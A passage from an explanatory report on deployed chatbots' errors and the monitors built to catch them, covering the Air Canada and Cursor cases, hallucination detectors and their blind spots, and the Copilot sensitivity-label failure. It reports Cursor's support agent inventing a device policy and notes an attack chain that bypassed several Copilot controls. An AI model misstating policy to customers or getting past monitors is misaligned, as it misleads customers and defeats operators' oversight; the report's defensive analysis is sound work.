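LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be true, because accuracy can average 90% across all topics and still be lower on questions where the answer depends on income thresholds and exceptions. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the March release.

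Ian Murray, then the minister responsible for digital government, told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". Public Sector Network objects that a human adviser can ask for missing details, look at the person's records or pass the case to a colleague. The chatbot's accuracy score covers only the answer it gives. The objection is fair, but the developers are partly addressing it. Chat can already ask clarifying questions, and they are working on a way to transfer users to departmental staff.

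For now, a taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, may be bound by its incorrect advice if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it was an abuse of power. Which? thinks chatbot users are unlikely to meet that test, because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers. LITRG recommends reading the full reply, following the links to the guidance and keeping a screenshot.

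## Two invented customer-service policies and the monitors that look for such errors

Taxpayers misled by GOV.UK Chat may have no remedy, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for a false statement by its website's chatbot. The following year, a software company's AI support agent told customers about a rule the company had never made. Neither error involved an attacker, and both replies read like ordinary customer service.

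### A refund Air Canada did not offer

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces part of the reply. The chatbot said that customers who needed to travel at once or "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, and that page excluded requests made after the trip.

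Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot supplied it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

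Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Although people often cite the case as an AI hallucination, the chatbot may have followed a script that somebody wrote wrongly or forgot to update. Some of the monitors described below would catch one kind of error and miss the other.

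### A device limit Cursor did not have

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by Anysphere. In April 2025 it began logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI agent. The email, as quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Anysphere had no such policy.

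The story spread quickly among programmers, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use several machines. The logouts apparently came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere refunded the customer who had reported the problem and began labelling AI replies in its support emails.

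The agent probably had no correct explanation to give, because Anysphere was still looking for the bug. It could have replied that it had no explanation, or passed the email to an employee who might have one. Instead, it invented a limit on the number of devices, which was plausible because many software companies have one.

### Why other filters would pass both replies

Like the clinic's wrong opening time, the two replies contain nothing that a data filter or a moderation filter is designed to detect. A banned-word list would catch them only if it included words such as "refund" or "subscription", which a customer-service agent needs regularly.

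A rule banning the phrase "one device per subscription", which Anysphere could have added after the event, would not catch the next invented policy. It would also block a reply telling customers that Cursor has no limit of one device per subscription. To catch the error itself, a monitor needs something to compare the reply with.

### Checking each claim against a source

A grounding check first splits the reply into claims, each small enough to be true or false as a whole. The software then searches the operator's documents for passages relevant to each claim, and a model compares the claim with those passages. Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (*HalluScan*, 2026).

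Applied to the two replies, the check would give results like these, assuming that it had the right documents.

| Reply | Claim | What the company's documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | A policy offering them | Supported |
| Air Canada | People who have already travelled can apply | A page excluding requests after travel | Contradicted |
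| Cursor | A subscription covers one device | Nothing on the subject | Unsupported |
| Cursor | The limit is a security feature | Nothing on the subject | Unsupported |

Splitting the answer into separate claims matters a good deal in the Air Canada case. One sentence in the chatbot's answer covered both people who needed to travel immediately and people who had already travelled. A checker that compared the whole sentence with the linked page would find the same fare and family circumstances in both, and might well pass it. The contradiction is clear when the checker compares the claim about past travel on its own.

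Cursor's reply is harder to catch. Companies rarely write down rules they don't have, so Anysphere may have had no page that contradicted the email. In that case, a monitor that flags only contradictions would have missed it. A monitor that also flags unsupported claims would have caught it, but would raise more false alarms. For example, it would flag an agent's correct advice that restarting the editor fixes a login problem if no help page mentioned this.

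Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls hallucinations intrinsic when they contradict the material given to the model, and extrinsic when they conflict with its training data or with reality. The device limit was extrinsic. Nobody outside Air Canada can classify the refund policy, because the ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot was given the linked page.

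A grounding check also depends on its source being correct. If an old help page still promised refunds after travel, a reply that repeated the promise would pass. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 replies from a deployed Korean financial chatbot as errors, a broad category that included answers based on outdated reference documents. Domain experts then inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the inspected cases were typical of the errors, about 22% of the chatbot's replies contained a hallucination. Some of the remaining errors may have been replies that accurately repeated an outdated document.

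Sources can also disagree. If Air Canada's library had contained both the bereavement page and an outdated script for the chatbot, a search could have returned either. No detector can determine from the text alone which document takes precedence, so someone at the company has to decide and remove or mark the other.

### Measuring disagreement between repeated replies

Another family of methods needs no source. The software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ, on the theory that they will stay the same if the model has learned the fact and vary if it has not.

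This is awkward to measure because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" as replies to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal applied to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, therefore compares meanings. An NLI model puts two replies in the same group if each follows from the other. The software then treats the share of replies in each group as a probability p and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups.

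Suppose an operator asks a support agent ten times whether a subscription covers two computers. Six replies amount to yes, three to no, and one to yes for an extra fee. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. Ten replies with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30. If the operator's threshold is 0.5, the monitor flags this question. It doesn't identify the right answer, and it flags the question even if the customer was about to receive one of the six correct replies.

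Suppose all ten replies wrongly limit the subscription to one device. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0 and the monitor misses the error. A script that always gives the same wrong refund rule would also score 0, as would a model that copies the rule from an outdated page. Nobody has published repeated answers from Cursor's agent to the same question, so it is unknown whether semantic entropy would have caught the device limit.

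The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating ten replies takes ten times as much as generating one, and the NLI model then has to compare each of the 45 pairs of replies in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a Bayesian estimate to reduce the number of replies needed for the same performance by 41% on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that need less compute because they estimate the uncertainty without the repeated sampling.

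Long replies need a further adaptation because two five-paragraph emails will rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time, checks whether each of 25 fresh replies supports it, contradicts it or does neither, and then computes the entropy over those three groups. If 24 replies contradict the claim and one supports it, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, because the replies largely agree with each other. A monitor built this way should therefore also check whether most replies support the claim or contradict it.

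In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent and inconsistent errors made by four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's answers at temperature 0 to questions from a science set and a trivia set. When an answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a higher temperature. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

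Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The collapse follows largely from the definition, because a method that measures disagreement can't detect errors selected for having none. Two other results are more informative. Across nine model sizes from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that holds for today's much stronger models, which the experiment didn't include, sampling catches a shrinking share of errors. Detectors that didn't rely on sampling, including ones that read the model's internal state, also did worse on self-consistent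 errors.

Using a second model helped detect self-consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the internal state of a second model as it read the first model's answer. In one comparison, the classifier for the original model scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors, one for a larger model from a different family scored 0.87, and the two together scored 0.88. This is relevant to GOV.UK Chat, where the same model may both write and check the answers. However, a second model would help less with a wrong document, because both models would read the same one.

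### Asking another model to judge

An LLM judge can check grounding in a single call. The prompt contains the question, the source passages and the reply, with instructions to decide whether the passages support everything in the reply. The judge handles loose wording and can give reasons for its verdict. *HalluScan* cautions that the judge may itself hallucinate and that it adds considerable cost.

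Like any other checker, the judge needs the source. Without Anysphere's documents, it could only assess whether a limit of one device per subscription sounds plausible, which it does. Even with the documents, a judge can make mistakes when following a chain of conditions. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example about admission to a park.

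The normal fee is $50, and in the low season it falls to 75% of that. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and credits come in batches of five. Anyone who uses them has their discount capped at 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

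With the full discount, the senior pays $10 plus 60% of $37.50, which comes to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. That is 35 cents too much. With credits, the discount is smaller and admission comes to $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of that and cost only $9. The senior then pays $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, and gets in. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude, acting as judges, approved the chatbot's wrong answer with plausible but flawed reasoning. Both models are older, and current ones may well get this example right.

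### Turning the policy into logic

The park example comes from the developers of Automated Reasoning checks, a guardrail that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells as part of its Bedrock platform. The guardrail uses language models to translate text into logic. A conventional program called an SMT solver then does the reasoning by checking whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once.

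Before any customer asks a question, the operator uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules, which the operator's staff can inspect and correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example rule that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. When a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible and the chatbot says yes, several language models separately translate the exchange into two facts (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). By default, they must all agree on the translation. The solver then looks for a case where the rules and facts hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the result is "valid".

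Suppose the employee has worked for only six months and the chatbot still answers yes. The solver returns "satisfiable", meaning that the claim is possible but doesn't follow from the rule. The rule covers only people with more than 12 months' service and doesn't exclude anybody else, so the solver finds one situation in which the employee is eligible and another in which they aren't. To get "invalid", somebody has to add the rule that nobody qualifies before 12 months. Human readers take that for granted, and policy documents often leave it out.

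The "satisfiable" result can also help catch omissions, such as the one in GOV.UK Chat's reported answer about tax-free childcare. If the income rule were written in logical form, the solver could find one situation with no other income, where the reply is true, and another with £50 of taxable interest, where it is false. Comparing the two would show which condition the reply left out.

A rule excluding refunds after travel would give "invalid" for the Air Canada reply. The system could check the claim in the Cursor email only if the policy included a variable for the number of devices. Without one, it has no way to express the claim and leaves it unchecked. AWS warns that even a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that match the policy's variables. For example, a student's claim that they may submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note could pass if no variable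 records whether the note is genuine.

The solver's reasoning is sound, but a language model does the translation and can get it wrong. Translating everything three times adds 5 to 15 seconds on average. Replies also can't be streamed, because the check requires the complete reply.

### What the detectors catch and what they block

An and colleagues compared these approaches on questions about policy documents. They started from answers that people had labelled and made bad versions by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 good examples and 186 bad ones, including 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. They ran each method three times on every example because verdicts can vary. They counted approval of a good answer as a success, but the rates below show how often each method flagged answers.

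| Method | Bad answers flagged (detection rate) | Good answers flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98% | 85% |
| Three LLM judges, all of which must approve | 95% | 68% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 91% | 45% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled replies | 79% | 14% |
| MiniCheck, which tests separate claims | 65% | 16% |

Most of the researchers work for AWS, and they tested its product as strictly as they could justify. They aimed for "soundness" above 99%, meaning that wrong approvals make up less than 1% of all decisions, and the product achieved 99.4%. However, a check that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure, and the product's ordinary accuracy was 42%. AWS advertised the checks at launch under the title *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which an operator could wrongly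 take to mean that 99% of verdicts will be right.

Suppose a service sends 10,000 replies and 100 of them are false. At the rates in this test, Automated Reasoning checks would approve about 1,480 replies, of which roughly one in 800 would be false. SelfCheckGPT would approve about 8,560, of which roughly one in 400 would be false. The stricter method halves the error rate among approved replies but leaves the operator with about 7,000 more unapproved replies to handle. That may be worthwhile for an insurer confirming what a policy covers, but it plainly isn't for a shop answering questions about opening hours.

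These figures come from rules that nobody had corrected, so a careful policy owner can improve on them. In a separate trial on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human work reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 18 bad answers to none, and false alarms from 33 of 44 good answers to 24. With only 18 bad answers, the true miss rate could still be 15%, and the people correcting the rules had already used some of the test questions. They also found ambiguities in the policy, such as whether a passenger can claim a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late.

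The larger doubt is that the researchers manufactured the bad answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four collections of answers with sources. On HaluEval, whose errors are synthetic, every detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) above 0.8, and one reached 0.996. On collections of errors that models had made naturally, the scores stayed below 0.7. On one of these, they fell by a further 0.09 to 0.23 when the source texts were longer than 5,000 characters. Making an error by deleting a condition may leave a regular trace that a detector can learn, and a model's own mistakes may not have that trace.

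RAGTruth is the best-known collection of natural errors. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes it as a set of answers, summaries and data descriptions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2, in which people marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a trained detector on RAGTruth's 2,700 test replies. The detector flagged 78.5% of the replies that contained errors and 10% of those that didn't. Its F1 of about 0.8 is higher than earlier results, but it comes from a single benchmark whose models are now several generations old. *RAGognizer* (2026) found that trained detectors such as LettuceDetect do well on data like their training data but worse on other data.

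Results for sampling methods vary at least as much. SelfCheckGPT had the highest accuracy of any method in An and colleagues' comparison, but its best variant had an AUROC of only 0.58 in *BEACON* (2026), not much better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 on the same benchmark, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.82. Operators can learn little from a published score unless they know how closely the test resembles their own questions and documents.

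Checking individual claims is harder than checking whole replies. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a 2026 paper on answers about heart disease, people audited the claims that an automatic verifier had flagged. The verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims, depending on how the researchers divided and filtered the guidelines, and at best 50.6% of these were real hallucinations. The best arrangement searched only relevant sections, which removed passages that matched a claim closely but came from the wrong context.

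### Blocking, rewriting, warning or asking a person

Most detectors only return a verdict, and the operator has to decide what follows. Automated Reasoning checks, for instance, never block anything themselves, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

Blocking is the simplest response and suits a reply that contradicts a clear rule. It would have spared Air Canada the case. Blocking every flagged reply is tolerable only if the false-alarm rate is low.

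Regenerating the reply often works better, particularly if the model is given the errors in its first attempt. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, feeding the solver's findings back to the model. The share of answers that passed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The model could often repair an answer that lacked a condition by adding it.

But repeated attempts also give bad replies more chances to get through. Suppose a checker misses 20% of bad replies, and the model has no good answer and produces a new bad reply each time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad reply passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Something like this happened with the 14 unanswerable questions. After up to ten revisions, three of the judging methods had approved answers to all 14, the panel of three judges had approved answers to nine, and Automated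 Reasoning checks had approved an answer to one. An operator who regenerates replies should therefore limit attempts and let the assistant reply that it can't answer.

Automatic repair can also damage good text. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the verifier that selected individual claims for repair found 86% of the unsupported ones, but 60% of the claims it selected were already supported. The study didn't measure whether readers were better off with the repaired replies.

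AWS suggests adding a warning when an answer may be incomplete, which lets the customer still see the reply. The warning has to be specific and come early to do much good, because the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group worries that people stop reading after a confident first line. It also may not protect the operator. Air Canada's reply linked to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

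Human review of flagged replies suits email better than live chat, because email customers expect to wait. Anysphere was using AI as the first filter for its support email, and an employee who saw Sam's draft would probably have known that there was no device limit. Reviewing every flagged reply might take more staff than the AI saves, but an operator could hold back only unsupported replies that state a policy, a price or an entitlement. Counting those flags is also useful, because several drafts in one morning that explain the same unexpected logout with a rule nobody can find would suggest a fault in the product.

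## Microsoft 365 Copilot: confidentiality labels and an assistant that summarises what it reads

For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that customers had configured it to exclude. Such summaries can be accurate, so a hallucination monitor would not have flagged them. Copilot is an assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Its chat feature, Copilot Chat, can answer questions from a user's mailbox and from files their employer stores with Microsoft. Customers were paying for 15 million Copilot seats at the time, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

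### How a label keeps an item out of a summary

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email, such as "Public", "Internal" or "Highly Confidential". Each organisation defines its own labels, and administrators rank them by sensitivity. Office programs store the label in the item's metadata, which is data stored alongside its text, so the label stays with the item wherever somebody saves it, as Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains. An employee can choose a label by hand, the organisation can set a default, or software can apply one when it detects certain kinds of data. Each item has at most one label from the organisation.

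A label that only marks an item doesn't stop Copilot from using it. To block Copilot, an administrator has to write a DLP policy in Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools. The policy pairs a condition (the item has the label "Confidential") with an action (prevent Copilot from processing it). If the search for a user's question finds such an item, the software leaves its content out of the material for the reply. According to Microsoft, the item can still appear among the citations, so its title may reveal confidential information.

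Microsoft 365 for IT Pros shows the rule working. Its reviewer sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

Access control determines only whether a user may open an item. Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, so it shouldn't return a file that person couldn't open. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can read a document library because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. The library contains board papers labelled Highly Confidential. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises these papers, and every permission has worked as configured. A DLP rule would keep the papers out of the summary, but the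 analyst could still open and read them.

There are reasons to hide files from an assistant even when its user is free to read them. The analyst might never have gone looking for the board papers, but a general question was enough to bring up their contents. The analyst can also paste the summary into a message to people who have no access to the library.

Encryption is a stricter alternative. A label can encrypt a document and let people view it without giving them the right to copy its text, and Copilot then can't summarise it for them. But these people also can't copy text from the document for legitimate reasons.

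### The failure in Sent Items and Drafts

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite a configured policy. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and issued a service alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* draws on a log of Microsoft's alerts from that day. The company identified a "code issue" and started to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later it dated the problem to 21 January, but did not make clear whether the fault began then or customers first noticed it then. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most of the affected environments by 20 February.

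The fault affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes appear to have been safe, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations or emails were involved. The control was fairly new. Microsoft had planned to extend label-based blocking to emails between June and September 2025, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels*.

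Ordinary encryption would not have been a reliable substitute in these two folders, because most people wrote their sent mail and drafts themselves. Microsoft notes that whoever encrypts an item keeps every right over it, including the right to copy, so Copilot can always return it to that person.

The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator skimming service notices could easily have mistaken that for a problem with summary quality. The alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it.

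### What Microsoft's reply answers

Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* prints Microsoft's statement in full. Microsoft conceded that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails a user had written, but said this gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact".

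Microsoft's reply about access is credible. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Copilot showed one employee another's mailbox, and people generally know what is in the emails they have written. But customers had set up the DLP rule for items that the user was allowed to open, because access control already covered the rest. Microsoft could have given the same answer if the rule had never blocked any email. The policies may have remained in the settings, but they had no effect on two folders for several weeks.

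The reply also leaves open where the summaries went. Suppose a manager asks Copilot to draft a project update for the whole department, and the draft includes a detail from a confidential email that the manager sent last summer and the department wasn't authorised to see. A careful manager would notice, but people use such assistants partly to avoid rereading old emails. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had leaked across boundaries within organisations and got no answer to that question. There is no public evidence of such a leak.

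Summaries can also outlast the conversation, since Microsoft says it stores prompts and replies in the user's mailbox, where an organisation's investigators can search them. Sent mail often quotes other people, so an organisation that had promised to keep a client's messages away from AI tools would have broken that promise as soon as Copilot summarised a reply quoting one, no matter who read the summary.

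### An error that one test could have found

Microsoft's only published technical explanation is that a "code issue" allowed Copilot to pick up items in the two folders despite their labels. The cause seems to have been an ordinary mistake in a fixed rule because, as far as anyone has reported, whether Copilot picked up a labelled email depended on its folder rather than its wording or chance in the model's choice of tokens.

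In Microsoft's design, the software is supposed to withhold the content of a labelled email from the model, so a model that was better at following instructions would not have prevented this failure. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction". Her description would fit a system that gave the model the email and instructed it not to reveal the content.

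This makes the fault much easier to test for than an occasional hallucination, which can take hundreds of trials to find. One labelled email in Sent Items and one question about it would probably have been enough to reveal it. Tony Redmond, who runs the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, called the incident an "embarrassing security glitch". Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so it is an obvious folder to check.

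Customers can run the same test. An administrator puts a labelled email about an invented project in each folder, then asks Copilot about the project by name. The name should be unusual, because otherwise Copilot might omit the email only because its search failed to find it. Testing three labels in five folders takes 15 questions. The administrator has to repeat them regularly, since Microsoft can change the software at any time. After editing a policy, the administrator should wait four hours before testing, because changes can take that long to reach Copilot.

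### What a later check would have had to recognise

Suppose Priya Nair, an operations director, sends her chief executive an email labelled Confidential: "We close Leeds on 28 March. 140 jobs go. Nothing to the staff until I've spoken to Tom." Weeks later, she asks Copilot Chat what is coming up in spring. Because of the fault, Copilot reads the email and replies: "The Leeds site winds down at the end of March, affecting about 140 colleagues. You planned to speak to Tom before any wider discussion."

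The label was in the email's metadata, and the reply is new text without that metadata. Searching the reply for "confidential" finds nothing because Priya never typed the word. The reply contains no card or passport number to match, and a ban on the phrase "close Leeds" would not catch "winds down". A grounding check and a moderation filter would both pass the reply.

A classifier trained to recognise talk of redundancies might flag the reply, but it would also flag the company's guidance on redundancy pay and a news report about a competitor's factory. The reply is confidential because the company hasn't announced the closure, not because of its wording, and the same sentence would be harmless the day after the announcement.

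A checker therefore needs a way to identify which information is protected. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes such a checker in a design called FlowSeal. A separate call to a language model receives the relevant protected records and the proposed output, and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation might reveal protected information. If it received Priya's email, the checker would have a good chance of recognising a reworded mention of the Leeds closure. But the system must first select the email as a protected record. If the checker relied on the same faulty code to find labelled items, it would never receive the email, and both layers would fail.

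The software could instead look up the labels of all of a reply's sources just before displaying it, and withhold the reply if any source should have been excluded. This would require separate code and a reliable record of the sources, but no understanding of the text. Extra layers can still fail together under attack. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a Copilot vulnerability, since patched, in which a single attack chain got past several controls.

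### Passing labels on to generated text

If the reply about Leeds had its own label, later checks could use that instead of analysing the text. Microsoft already labels some generated content this way. When Copilot creates a document, presentation or email from a labelled item, the new item inherits the label. If the sources have different labels, the new item gets the highest-ranked one, so a report based on one Confidential file and nine Internal ones becomes Confidential.

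Microsoft extended this on 1 July 2026 to files that Copilot generates from a conversation, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). Julian Kusenberg, an IT consultant, discussed an invented acquisition with Copilot using Highly Confidential material and then asked for a Word report. The report was automatically labelled Highly Confidential.

Copilot Chat also displays a label beside its replies, but Kusenberg points out that this is only a notice to the user and has no metadata. If Priya copied the sentence about Leeds into a new email by hand, the notice would not be copied with it. Messages also don't inherit the label of the team or site they belong to, so a summary of a channel in a Confidential team doesn't get a label from the team.

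Taking the highest label is crude, but nobody has a precise method. It is a form of information-flow control, in which software attaches labels to data, tracks them as the data moves and enforces rules based on them. In a conventional program, engineers can often trace which inputs affected a result. If a program adds a price and a tax, for example, the customer's address doesn't affect the total. In a language model, any part of the prompt may influence any part of the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore calls tracking labels through a model an open problem, and concludes that for now the output has to carry the labels of everything that went in. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the same cautious approach.

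The drawback is over-blocking. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command-line environment for AI agents, acknowledges that the environment's outputs can pick up labels from inputs that did not influence them. Suppose an assistant reads ten documents for each reply and 5% of all documents are Confidential. If the documents are independent, about 40% of replies (1 − 0.95^10) become Confidential. If each reply depends on only one of the ten, only 5% of replies need the label, so about seven in eight Confidential replies are labelled unnecessarily.

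The problem grows when people save these replies. If Copilot later draws on ten saved replies for each new one, over 99% of the new replies will be labelled Confidential under the same assumptions. A DLP rule that excludes Confidential items would prevent this if it were in place from the start, because Copilot couldn't read the original Confidential documents. The problem therefore mainly affects organisations that let Copilot read Confidential items but restrict them elsewhere, or that add the rule later. Once the rule is added, Copilot could read almost none of the new replies, even those on harmless subjects such as the canteen menu.

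This spread of ever-stricter labels is called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of simulated agent systems and measured how much the labels reduced their usefulness. The loss depended substantially on a system's size and how it allocated tools, and some structural features had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss. Better design reduced the loss but couldn't eliminate it. They conclude that such systems also need ways to lower a label safely.

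One way is to estimate which sources influenced the reply and use only their labels. But the estimate can be wrong, and missing a source that did influence the reply would let confidential text out without a label. *SPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels but checks each item separately before displaying it, and redacts only those the user shouldn't see.

Microsoft leaves the decision to the user, who can replace an inherited label, or remove it if the organisation doesn't make labels mandatory. Priya is well placed to judge whether a canteen menu is confidential, but she is also the person most likely to remove a label because it is in her way. By default, users have to give a reason for lowering or removing a label. Administrators can review the reason, but by then Priya may have sent the document.

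### Sensitive data typed into prompts

Label rules cover stored items, but an employee can also type a customer's card number into Copilot. Microsoft added a control for this, with a preview planned for November 2025 and general release from March 2026, according to its roadmap (Microsoft, 2025). The control scans the prompt for data types that an administrator has selected, such as passport numbers, or formats that the organisation has defined. If it finds a match, Copilot doesn't reply or use the prompt to search the web or the organisation's files.

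A milder version, which Microsoft (2026) scheduled for release between March and June 2026, blocks only the web search, so Copilot still answers from internal documents. This suits an organisation that trusts Microsoft with its customers' details but doesn't want them to reach an outside search service. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data*, warns that administrators can confuse the two versions and enforce the wrong one.

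The control is now generally available, but it doesn't block anything by default. Microsoft explains that the default policy runs in simulation mode, which only logs matches until an administrator turns on enforcement. Simulation is a sensible way to count false alarms before they interrupt anyone's work, provided someone reviews the log. The scan also covers only text typed into the prompt, not the contents of uploaded files, a gap that Bertram still listed in October 2026.

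Since July 2026, users have seen one standard message when a DLP policy restricts a prompt, a labelled item or an external email. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that organisations can now link that message to their own guidance. The message is useful because employees need to know when an answer is incomplete.

Label-based rules still miss items that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers in Cowork, another part of Copilot, if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. If Priya had forgotten to label her email, the control would help only if Purview had classified it as sensitive, and a short note about Leeds and Tom contains little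 for a pattern to match.

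## A 2026 study with bait secrets: detecting sensitive data before a prompt is sent

Developers who build their own assistants often know less about where their prompts go than a company that uses Copilot, which knows that its prompts go to Microsoft. Many developers use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several inference providers, the companies that run the models. Some providers forward the request again. In 2026 the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts along the way by sending nearly two million that contained bait secrets.

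*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer defences.

### How a stolen key leads back to a provider

From July to November, Moore's team put unique secrets in each prompt. The bait included cloud access keys, server passwords, web links and references to private code repositories, according to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. The cloud keys were real AWS keys that opened only empty accounts, which logged every attempt to use them. Each key appeared in a single prompt and nobody had a legitimate reason to try it, so any attempt showed that somebody had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up the prompt's provider, model, router and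 privacy setting.

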